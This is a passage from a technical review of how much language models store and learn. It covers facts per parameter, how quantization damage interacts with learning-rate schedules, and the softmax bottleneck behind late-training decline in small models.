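| Number of features represented | Rises, then levels off at a number that depends on width | Keeps rising | Changes little after the early stages |
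| Overlap among rare features | Persists or grows | Falls | Persists |
| Features that share a neuron | Mostly features that rarely occur together | Fewer as training continues | Different features for each set of starting weights |

Early in training, the number of features should rise whether the network is short of capacity or training text, because in both cases it is still learning new features. Training a wider network on the same text would help distinguish the two cases. If the number of features levels off later in the wider network, the narrow one was probably running out of capacity.

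Overlap among rare features is more informative. In Liu and colleagues' fully trained toy networks, the rarer features overlapped more than random directions would, because the network had pushed them together to make room for common ones. In an undertrained language model, the vectors for rare features may still be close to their initial values, with overlaps near 1/*m*. If the model has too few dimensions for its features, more training should therefore push the rare ones closer together.

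Researchers could measure token vectors directly at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Features inside the network are harder to follow because dictionary learning would have to find them again at each checkpoint, and a change in the dictionary could be mistaken for a change in the model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with tracking how polysemanticity emerges during training. To separate the effect of having too many features from the effect of training, such a study would also need to vary the model's width and starting weights.

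Training models from different starting weights would show whether the same features share neurons each time. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, because those features can't interfere. If models with different starting weights all combine the same rarely co-occurring features, the combinations are unlikely to be random. Different combinations would be weaker evidence against a shortage of room. Among thousands of rare features, many pairs are about equally harmless to combine, so even a network that is short of room could end up with any of them by chance.

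## How many facts a model stores per parameter

Researchers can count the facts a language model recalls more easily than the features inside it. A model might fail to recall a fact because it has too few parameters or because its training text mentioned the fact too rarely. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) separated these causes by training networks on invented facts and controlling how often each fact appeared.

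### Counting bits with invented people

Specifying one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and chose each person's attributes at random, so a network could learn the attributes only by storing them.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
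| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Allen-Zhu and Li drew the names from 160 million possibilities, so the names also add about 10.6 bits per person in a set of 100,000. They turned the attributes into short English biographies and trained GPT-2-style networks only on these biographies.

After training, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on the tokens that carry names and attribute values, ignoring stock phrases. If a network gives a person's correct values a combined probability of one in eight, it is missing three of the 47.6 bits and has stored 44.6. Dividing the total for all people by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. They proved that a network can't reach a given accuracy on such data without holding about this many bits. The networks could also use the facts outside the original sentences. After fine-tuning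 on questions about half the people, they could answer most of the same questions about the other half.

### From 100 exposures to 1,000

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text, in whatever wording. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the networks that stored the most held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the most any network held was about 1 bit per parameter. The networks had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and their depth and width made little difference to how much they stored per parameter.

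This is the clearest extended-training test of a capacity explanation so far, because the facts and the range of network sizes stayed the same while the number of exposures changed. Networks that peaked at 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures were not full, yet their peak storage grew in proportion to their size, just as it did after 1,000 exposures. Someone who stopped training after 100 exposures could easily have mistaken 1 bit per parameter for the networks' capacity.

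Allen-Zhu and Li stopped training at 1,000 exposures, so their runs alone can't show that storage levels off there. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, allowed up to 40,000 exposures. They trained very small networks on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and looked for the smallest network that could recall every fact. For their six largest sets, with 1,560 to 49,920 facts, that network stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Their set-up was different, but the close agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li's result after much more training suggests that 2 bits per parameter is near the limit for this kind of data.

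An exposure isn't the same as an epoch. Allen-Zhu and Li had 50 sentence templates per attribute and shuffled the sentences, so a network could meet the same person 1,000 times without seeing the same biography twice. When they wrote only one biography per person, 1,000 exposures took 1,000 passes. Peak storage was still about 2 bits per parameter, though slightly lower, perhaps because the network also memorised the wording. (Repeating whole documents can cause other damage.)

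Models needed a lot of training text to reach the limit. In one run, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network of about 255 million parameters on biographies of 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures to each person. Judging by their batch size and number of steps, this took nearly 800 billion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter, even though the text contained only biographies. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, each person would have appeared six or seven times.

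### When the training recipe looks like capacity

At 100 exposures, Llama and Mistral networks stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2 networks, even with the best of several learning rates. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two transformed copies of their input and are harder to train. Removing all feed-forward layers cut storage by a factor of more than 1.5. After 1,000 exposures, both differences had almost disappeared, so these designs had mainly slowed learning.

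Basareh and colleagues found that tuning can matter even more. The number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but much more slowly than the number of facts when they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. They conclude that language models may be able to hold far more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest.

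That conclusion depends on leaving out the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave every subject and object its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. In the largest set, the facts contained about 700,000 bits, but the network had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Each of those parameters would have had to store about 150 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the table must have held most of the information.

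In a separate experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary by a factor of 48, and the minimum width rose from 6 to 45. The network with the small vocabulary had to store most of its facts outside the table, yet its storage per parameter, counting all parameters, was only slightly lower, at about 1.8 bits compared with 2.2.

### Random strings and what happens when data exceed capacity

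Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher capacity using text with no facts or grammar. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits of information and each 64-token sequence contains 704. The information the model stores about a sequence is 704 bits minus the bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions.

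Networks stored small datasets completely. Once the data exceeded a network's capacity, total storage stayed at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so adding sequences reduced the amount stored about each one. But in a network of about 7 million parameters, total storage on the two largest datasets was about 80 and 55 per cent of that level. The training settings imply that the network trained on each sequence about 500 times in the smaller of these datasets and 250 times in the larger. Morris and colleagues expected both totals to rise with more training, so the shortfall probably came from training on each sequence too few times.

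The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Morris and colleagues, who found 3.6, counted every token in an exact string, and their network had nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2, counted only names and attribute values, although their networks also had to learn how sentences work and how to find the same fact from differently worded prompts. Those skills probably use parameters without adding to the bits counted. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so a figure for one task and architecture may not apply to another.

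Morris and colleagues also trained networks on web text. They estimated how much a network had stored about its particular training passages, as opposed to language in general, by comparing it with a stronger model trained on more text. This amount first rose with the size of the dataset, then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network that can't store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

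### Precision and inactive experts

A parameter stored as a 16-bit number could in principle hold 16 bits, so these networks use only a small part of the available precision. Morris and colleagues found that training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised capacity by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also quantized networks after training. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers (int8) hardly affected the stored facts, even in networks that already held 2 bits per parameter. With 4-bit integers (int4), capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss came from rounding weights that had been trained at higher precision. Networks trained with 4-bit weights might do better.

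Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts networks with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token. After 1,000 exposures, dense networks stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as these networks, counting all parameters. The amount a network can store therefore depends much more on its total parameters than on its active ones.

### A common fact and a rare fact in one model

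At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold 16 billion bits, enough for the birth dates of a billion people. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits. Even that is only about 0.002 bits for each of the model's 15 trillion training tokens, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text word for word.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how often text mentions a fact. The researchers counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. For questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the Pile typically contained between 100 and 100,000 such documents. The researchers checked a sample of these documents by hand and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question.

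Llama 3's training text is about 50 times as large as the Pile. The table is based on the assumptions that the mix of documents is similar to the Pile's, that training goes through the text once, and that each document containing the answer counts as one exposure.

| Fact | Relevant documents in the Pile | Estimated exposures for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easy quiz question | 100,000 | 1.7 million |
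| Answer to a hard quiz question | 100 | 1,700 |
| Minor official's date of birth | 1 | 17 |

Both quiz facts have had more than 1,000 exposures, the level at which models trained on invented biographies reach their storage limit. If the model can't recall one of them, too little capacity is a more plausible reason than too few exposures. The date of birth has had only 17 exposures, so the model might fail to learn it even with plenty of capacity. Capacity can therefore limit recall of common facts while exposure limits recall of rare ones. The exposure estimates are crude, but even if they were five times too low, the date of birth would have had fewer than 100 exposures.

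### Facts compete with other text

The effect of an exposure also depends on the rest of the training data, which this example leaves out. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web pages. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up a quarter of the tokens or less, and recall began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, recall stayed near zero even after Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures.

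By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, those biographies contain less than 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could hold 140 million. Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the network to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they use. A stored bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so its value is the fact's frequency, *f*. If the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as A/M^α, one more bit spent on web text lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). When facts make up only a small share of the text, storing one is worthwhile if

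f > αA / M^(α+1)

Larger networks should learn rarer facts because they have already learned the most useful patterns in web text. In experiments with varied fact frequencies, the minimum frequency at which a network could learn a fact was proportional to model size to the power −1.15, close to the theory's prediction of −1.28. A network ten times as large could therefore learn facts that appeared roughly one-fourteenth as often.

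In this theory, a fact's share of the text matters as well as its number of exposures. For the 70-million-parameter network, the threshold was roughly one mention per 100 million tokens. Extending the fitted power law to 8 billion parameters gives a threshold of one mention per 25 billion tokens, or about 600 mentions in Llama 3's training text. This is a long extrapolation, but it puts the hard quiz fact above the threshold and the date of birth far below it. If it holds, repeating the whole corpus would give the date of birth more exposures without making it worth storing. Adding new documents that give the official's date of birth would raise both the fact's exposures and its share of the text.

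Allen-Zhu and Li also diluted their biographies, but longer training helped much more in their experiment. They filled seven eighths of the text with biographies of other invented people, drawn from a set of 100 million. After 100 exposures, networks stored 20 times less about the original people than they did without the filler. After 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less than undiluted networks did after 100. Most of the filler people never appeared, so the networks had little to store about them. Web text contains many reusable patterns, which may be why it competed for capacity in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

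Two variations support this interpretation. Filler about the same 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of each useful biography, the reduction in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold. The token doesn't increase the network's capacity, so most of the original reduction must have come from the difficulty of learning.

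### Evidence from real text

Estimates based on invented biographies could be too high or too low for web text. Real facts are often related, which can reduce the capacity needed to store them. When Basareh and colleagues used symmetric relations (if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's), networks needed less width for the same number of facts. But a network trained on real text must also use capacity for grammar, reasoning and much else. The figure of 16 billion bits for Llama 3 8B is therefore a rough ceiling, not a prediction of how many facts the model stores.

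More realistic biographies have produced similar results. Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA2 write 40 versions of each invented biography, and peak storage stayed near 2 bits per parameter, though it fell somewhat in larger networks and more in small ones. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mix that included Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people. When they used only half the biographies but kept their total share of the text at 10 per cent, the model learned four times as many facts. Each remaining person appeared twice as often, which apparently raised many facts above the threshold for being learned.

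Exposure also matters in ordinary pretraining. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its pretraining data, and over 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained two versions of a 4.8-billion-parameter model for one epoch, one with and one without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many of them.

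Model size also made a large difference. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. The small model had many chances to learn those answers, so limited capacity probably contributed to its failures. Larger models also did better on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They may learn more from each exposure or have a lower frequency threshold, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

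Gu and colleagues looked for their threshold in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. The threshold popularity generally fell as a power of model size, as the theory predicts, but the rate differed between families.

Models released in different years provide another, less controlled test of extended training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), from the company Pine AI, tested models on up to 1,400 questions, many about obscure people and institutions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

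Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did little better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over this period, developers greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. If too few exposures had been the main limit, newer models should have known more obscure facts, so the result favours a capacity explanation.

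But the extra tokens may have contained few new mentions of obscure facts, especially if developers added mathematics, code or rewritten text. Fine-tuning can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably strengthened the link with size.

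## Damage from quantization as a measure of used capacity

Counting stored facts requires text whose facts a researcher has invented or can list. Rounding the weights is a cruder way to measure used capacity, but it works on any finished model. Post-training quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits without retraining it, which saves memory but usually does some damage, measured as the rise in loss. One explanation for the damage is that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it. If so, a model that tolerates coarse rounding has unused capacity.

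Mild rounding can't test this idea, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks lost hardly any facts at 8 bits even when they were full. The argument therefore depends on results at about 4 bits or fewer.

### Rounding four weights

With 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values, which a computer stores as the integers from −8 to 7. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to an integer. To run the model, the computer multiplies the integers by the step size. A common step size is the largest weight divided by the largest integer, which is 7 for 4 bits and 3 for 3 bits.

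Suppose a neuron has four weights and receives the inputs 1, 2, −1 and 1.

| Precision | Step | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.70, 0.32, −0.11, 0.04 | 1.49 |
| 4 bits | 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30, −0.10, 0 | 1.40 |
| 3 bits | 0.23 | 0.70, 0.23, 0, 0 | 1.17 |

A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the first weight were 2.10, the 4-bit step would be 0.30 and the last two weights would both become zero. Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own step. GPTQ, the main method in most of the studies below, also rounds the weights in stages. After each stage, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error in the output, which it estimates from sample text.

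### Evidence that longer training makes rounding more harmful

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained networks with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million non-embedding parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized them with GPTQ. At every size, more training tokens meant more damage. For the same number of tokens, larger networks suffered less. The researchers fitted this formula:

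δ = C · (D^0.507 / N^0.344) · e^(−P/0.591)

Here δ is the damage, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. Doubling the training tokens raises the damage by 42 per cent, and doubling the parameters lowers it by 21 per cent. Removing one bit per weight multiplies the damage by 5.4.

More pretraining can therefore make the quantized model worse. Before rounding, each extra token lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/D^1.5, where D is the number of training tokens. The extra damage per token shrinks only as 1/D^0.5, so it eventually outweighs the benefit. Kumar and colleagues saw the loss after coarse rounding rise as they added text to the smallest network's training. By their formula, each additional bit moves the turning point to about 5.4 times as many tokens, so the effect hardly matters at 8 bits. A network ten times as large reaches the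 turning point after only 2.2 times as many tokens.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They stopped at step 98,000, or about 206 billion tokens, because later checkpoints had probably begun a second pass over the text. Damage grew as D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens, and fell as models got larger. The exponent is close to the one in the other study.

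Ouyang and colleagues proposed using the damage from quantization to measure how fully a model is trained. They argue that if rounding does almost no harm, the model probably hasn't needed its full precision yet and is undertrained. But the result depends heavily on the number of bits. By their estimates, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach a damage of 0.2 after 17 trillion tokens at 4 bits, 1 trillion at 3 bits and 7 billion at 2 bits. The last figure is a tenth of a token per parameter, which is far too little text to train such a model fully.

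"Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs" predicts that quantization to 2 or 3 bits will severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens. That is nearly 500 times as many tokens as in the longest run measured, and the prediction assumes that the larger number of tokens caused the greater damage seen in longer runs.

### How the schedule confuses the comparison

In both studies, models trained on more tokens also differed in their learning-rate history. This is easiest to see in the Pythia checkpoints, because all those of one size come from the same run. Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine schedule, so a later checkpoint was trained on more text and has a lower learning rate. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the rate is half its peak midway through the run and 15 per cent of its peak three quarters of the way through.

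Ouyang and colleagues explain the growing damage by noting that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, so rounding pushes late weights outside their recent range. A falling learning rate would also make the changes smaller, regardless of how much the model had learned.

Kumar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a separate network for each combination of size and token count, each with its own cosine schedule. But a longer schedule also has a longer final phase. In a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.3 billion tokens in a run of 1.5 billion and 5.3 billion in a run of 26 billion. They repeated the experiment with a linear decay on the 30-million-parameter network and still found that damage grew with training. A linear decay also stretches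 with the run, so this check doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of a longer phase at low learning rates.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, used a schedule that can separate them. The schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Researchers can start a cooldown from several points in one long run to get finished models trained on different numbers of tokens.

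They trained a 160-million-parameter network on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and ran additional cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. Damage from 4-bit quantization rose slightly while the learning rate was constant and sharply during every cooldown. After the cooldowns, the damage was about the same at every token count. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, it would have nearly tripled between 12 and 100 billion tokens.

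Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison on networks with 70 million and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, damage again clearly grew with the number of training tokens. With the constant learning rate and cooldown, it grew more slowly in the smaller network and not at all in the larger one. The schedule therefore accounts for much of the earlier trend, and apparently all of it in the larger network.

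### SmolLM3 and OLMo 2

Much larger open models show the same jump. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, and its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens, or over 3,000 per parameter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that damage rose quickly at the start, stayed roughly level for most of the constant phase, and then rose sharply as the learning rate decayed. If damage had grown as D^0.53, it would have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

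In the OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, damage from quantization rose gradually during 4 to 6 trillion tokens of cosine learning-rate decay, then sharply during a short, steep linear decay. OLMo 2's developers switched to higher-quality text for that last phase, so the change in text may have contributed to the sharp rise. The experiment with the 160-million-parameter network is better evidence about the learning rate because it didn't depend on a change in text.

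SmolLM3's later training is also hard to reconcile with the idea that weights simply fill up. Quantization damage fell when the developers trained the model to handle longer texts, rose when they trained it on reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning. It should have risen at each stage if the model had more to store.

### Curvature

Rounding moves each weight a small distance, and the harm depends on how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Near a minimum, if the rounding errors are small and independent, the damage is roughly

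δ ≈ ½ Σ h_i e_i²

where e_i is the rounding error in weight *i* and h_i is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Twice the curvature means twice the damage from the same errors. The formula also gives a plausible reason why each bit matters so much. In the four-weight example, going from 4 bits to 3 makes the step 2.33 times as large, which multiplies the squared error by about 5.4. That matches the factor in Kumar and colleagues' fit, though partly by luck, since GPTQ's errors aren't independent.

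A high learning rate keeps a network out of sharply curved regions. With plain gradient descent and a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, a step at learning rate η changes the weight from w to (1 − ηh)w. The weight settles only if ηh is below 2, so the curvature must be below 20 at a rate of 0.1 and below 200 at a rate of 0.01. The optimisers for language models are more complicated, but lowering the rate could also let them settle in more sharply curved regions.

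Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the total curvature of the loss during training of their 160-million-parameter network. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the cooldowns, much as the damage did. They also trained networks with different peak learning rates. Higher rates left the final weights further from their rounded versions, yet the damage was smaller because the loss was flatter around them. These are correlations, and the researchers present the link between learning-rate decay, curvature and damage as a hypothesis.

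The runs with different peak learning rates are also more direct evidence against using quantization damage to measure what a network has learned. Networks of the same size, trained on the same amount of text at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003, reached similar losses before quantization, but 3-bit and 4-bit quantization damaged the one with the higher rate less. In a test with OLMo 2 7B on 300 billion tokens, higher learning rates again led to less damage at the same loss. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage, though by less.

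### Averaging the weights

Developers lower the learning rate partly because large steps keep the weights jittering around a good solution. Averaging several recent checkpoints removes some of this jitter without a cooldown. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their 160-million-parameter network at a constant rate and averaged the last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. Before rounding, the averaged network was better than the individual checkpoints but worse than networks that had gone through a cooldown. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged network had a lower loss than any of the others.

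The network therefore tolerated rounding better, even though its training text, number of parameters and capacity were the same. Averaging also worked across separate runs. For the three largest OLMo 2 models, the developers averaged the weights from several runs of the final training phase, and quantization damaged the averaged model less than any of the models used to make it.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain when averaging helps. They treat each checkpoint as the sum of steady progress, shared by all runs of the same kind, and random noise. An average contains less noise but lags behind the latest progress. If checkpoint *d* steps back has weight w_d in the average, the lag is Σ d·w_d and the share of the noise variance that remains is Σ w_d². For five checkpoints, two common schemes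 give:

| Average of five checkpoints | Lag, in checkpoints | Noise variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.0 | 20 per cent |
| Weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 fifteenths, newest first | 1.3 | 24 per cent |

Their theory predicts that the scheme with less noise works better under coarse rounding and the one with less lag works better under finer rounding. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, the ranking of the two schemes did reverse between 4 bits and 2 bits.

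The gain can be small in practice. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that, in a test on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaging checkpoints from the decay phase reduced the damage by up to 10 per cent with round-to-nearest and up to 2 per cent with GPTQ. When the developers trained the quantized model to imitate the original, averaging made no visible difference. Checkpoints from the decay phase already contain less jitter, which may be why averaging them helped so little.

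### What is left of the capacity explanation

Some growth in quantization damage remains after accounting for the learning-rate schedule. Damage kept growing slowly in the 70-million-parameter network and, while the learning rate was constant, slightly in the 160-million-parameter one. Small networks run out of capacity first, so a capacity effect should appear in them. But curvature might also build up slowly for other reasons, and both networks were too small to support many conclusions about the models that people use.

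A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing, in which the damage measures how much the network relies on fine precision. During a cooldown, the loss before rounding falls while the damage rises, so the network is probably improving through small adjustments to its weights that coarse rounding removes. The runs with different learning rates showed that two networks with the same loss can rely on precision to different degrees, so heavy reliance on it doesn't mean that a network has run out of parameters.

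Another result from Kumar and colleagues supports this reading. They trained networks with rounded weights from the start, which raised the loss as if the networks had fewer parameters. Such a network should be closer to full than a high-precision network trained on the same text, yet further rounding damaged it less because it had already learned to work with rounded weights.

Little damage from quantization is therefore poor evidence that a model is undertrained. SmolLM3 had already processed thousands of tokens per parameter just before its learning rate decayed, yet quantization damaged it much less at that point than afterwards.

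### Method, task and size

The measured damage also depends on the rounding method and the measure used. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 quantized versions of ten models on 11 benchmarks. It measured retention, the share of a model's score above chance that survives quantization. The table gives the 3-bit results for two of the models. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for a layer's typical inputs, and SPQR keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

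| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 60.0 per cent | 39.3 per cent |
| GPTQ | 81.6 per cent | 67.5 per cent |
| AWQ | 72.6 per cent | 73.4 per cent |
| SPQR | 89.2 per cent | 88.5 per cent |

Llama 3 8B was trained on over six times as many tokens per parameter as Llama 2 7B. It looks much fuller than Llama 2 with the first two methods, but almost equally full with the other two. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length, but a measure of used capacity shouldn't depend so much on the rounding method.

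Llama 3 8B kept 94 per cent of its benchmark performance when quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model would reach a damage of 0.4 after 13 trillion training tokens, meaning the typical probability it gives to the correct next token would fall by a third. Benchmarks and loss aren't directly comparable, but such a small drop in performance suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic.

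Zhou and colleagues traced the damage through the network by comparing the error in each layer's output with the strength of the original signal. The error from rounding depends on the size of the change to the weights, the strength of the signal, and how closely the change aligns with the layer's typical inputs. The last two vary with the task. For Qwen3-8B at 3 bits with GPTQ, retention was about 92 per cent on common-sense questions and 79 per cent on knowledge questions.

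The error then passes through the remaining layers, where it can grow or shrink:

R_(l+1) ≈ G_l · R_l + Q_l

Here R_l is the relative error entering layer *l*, Q_l is the new error from rounding that layer, and G_l is the factor by which the layer amplifies the existing error. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01, the final error is 0.30 when G is 1, but 0.66 when G is 1.05. Small Qwen3 models amplified the error over many middle layers, while larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged. Larger models also tended to introduce less error in each layer.

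At 3 bits, retention rose from 31 per cent in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 88 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter one. Spare capacity in the larger model could explain this, but so could weaker amplification of errors. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the length of training, so they can't tell whether a network that has learned more also amplifies errors more.

### Many token counts with the same decay

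Testing the effect of training length requires models of the same size, trained on very different numbers of tokens, that all complete the same learning-rate decay. The experiment with cooldowns from 12 to 100 billion tokens comes close, but it reached only about 625 tokens per parameter. Its description also gives the cooldown's length as both 1,900 steps and 10 per cent of the run, although 1,900 steps is only 1 per cent of the longest run. If the cooldown lengthened with the run, the effect of training length would again be confounded with that of the decay.

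Researchers could start with a 70-million-parameter network, since quantization damage kept growing at that size. They could train it at a constant learning rate and start identical cooldowns at 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens per parameter. The longest run would need 1.4 trillion tokens but only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. In a second set of runs, they could fix the number of tokens and vary only the length of the cooldown.

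If damage rises with the number of tokens even when the cooldown is the same, the schedule can't be the whole explanation. If limited capacity is the cause, the rise should also start later in a larger network trained in the same way. Repeating the measurements with several rounding methods would show whether the result depends on the method. Estimating the curvature of each finished model would show whether the network had used more of its capacity or only moved to a sharper part of the loss.

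## Small models that get worse late in training

Longer training can make a model worse after quantization, but some small models get worse during training itself. Researchers call this decline "saturation". A common explanation is that a network's small width limits what its output layer can represent, and that longer training exposes this limit.

### The decline in Pythia

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell at first but rose late in training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, dropped from 79.6 per cent at its best checkpoint to 73.4 per cent at its last. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped from 46.5 to 43.2 per cent over the same period.

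The decline recurs across training runs. *PolyPythias* covers ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Typical accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest models. The 410-million-parameter model seems to be a borderline case, since its loss rose but its accuracy did not fall.

Too little training can't explain the decline. By step 10,000, the 14-million-parameter model had processed 21 billion tokens, or about 1,500 per parameter. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because Godey and colleagues measured the loss on text from the models' training collection, where overfitting would normally lower it.

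Limited capacity doesn't fully explain why a small model gets worse late in training. If the network had a lower loss at an earlier checkpoint, it evidently had enough capacity for that better solution. Limited capacity can explain why the loss stops falling, but a rise means that training moved the weights to a worse solution. A capacity explanation therefore has to show why training would do this in a narrow network.

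### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's final layer has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by the hidden state to get the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A model of width *d* computes tens of thousands of scores from only *d* numbers.

Suppose the width is 1 and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, whose output vectors are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1.

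| Hidden state | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the table has only one independent row, which means its rank is 1. No hidden state can make B the most likely token. Changing the three output numbers wouldn't help, because one of them would always lie between the others or tie with one.

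A second dimension solves the problem because the output vectors can then point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A hidden state of length 1.39 pointing towards B gives B a score of 1.39 and the others −0.69, which softmax turns into probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The same works for A and C.

For any number of contexts, the full table of scores is

S = HWᵀ

Each row of H is a hidden state and each row of W is an output vector. Both matrices have *d* columns, so the score matrix S = HWᵀ has rank at most *d*. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above *d* + 1, the model can't match it exactly, however long it trains. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

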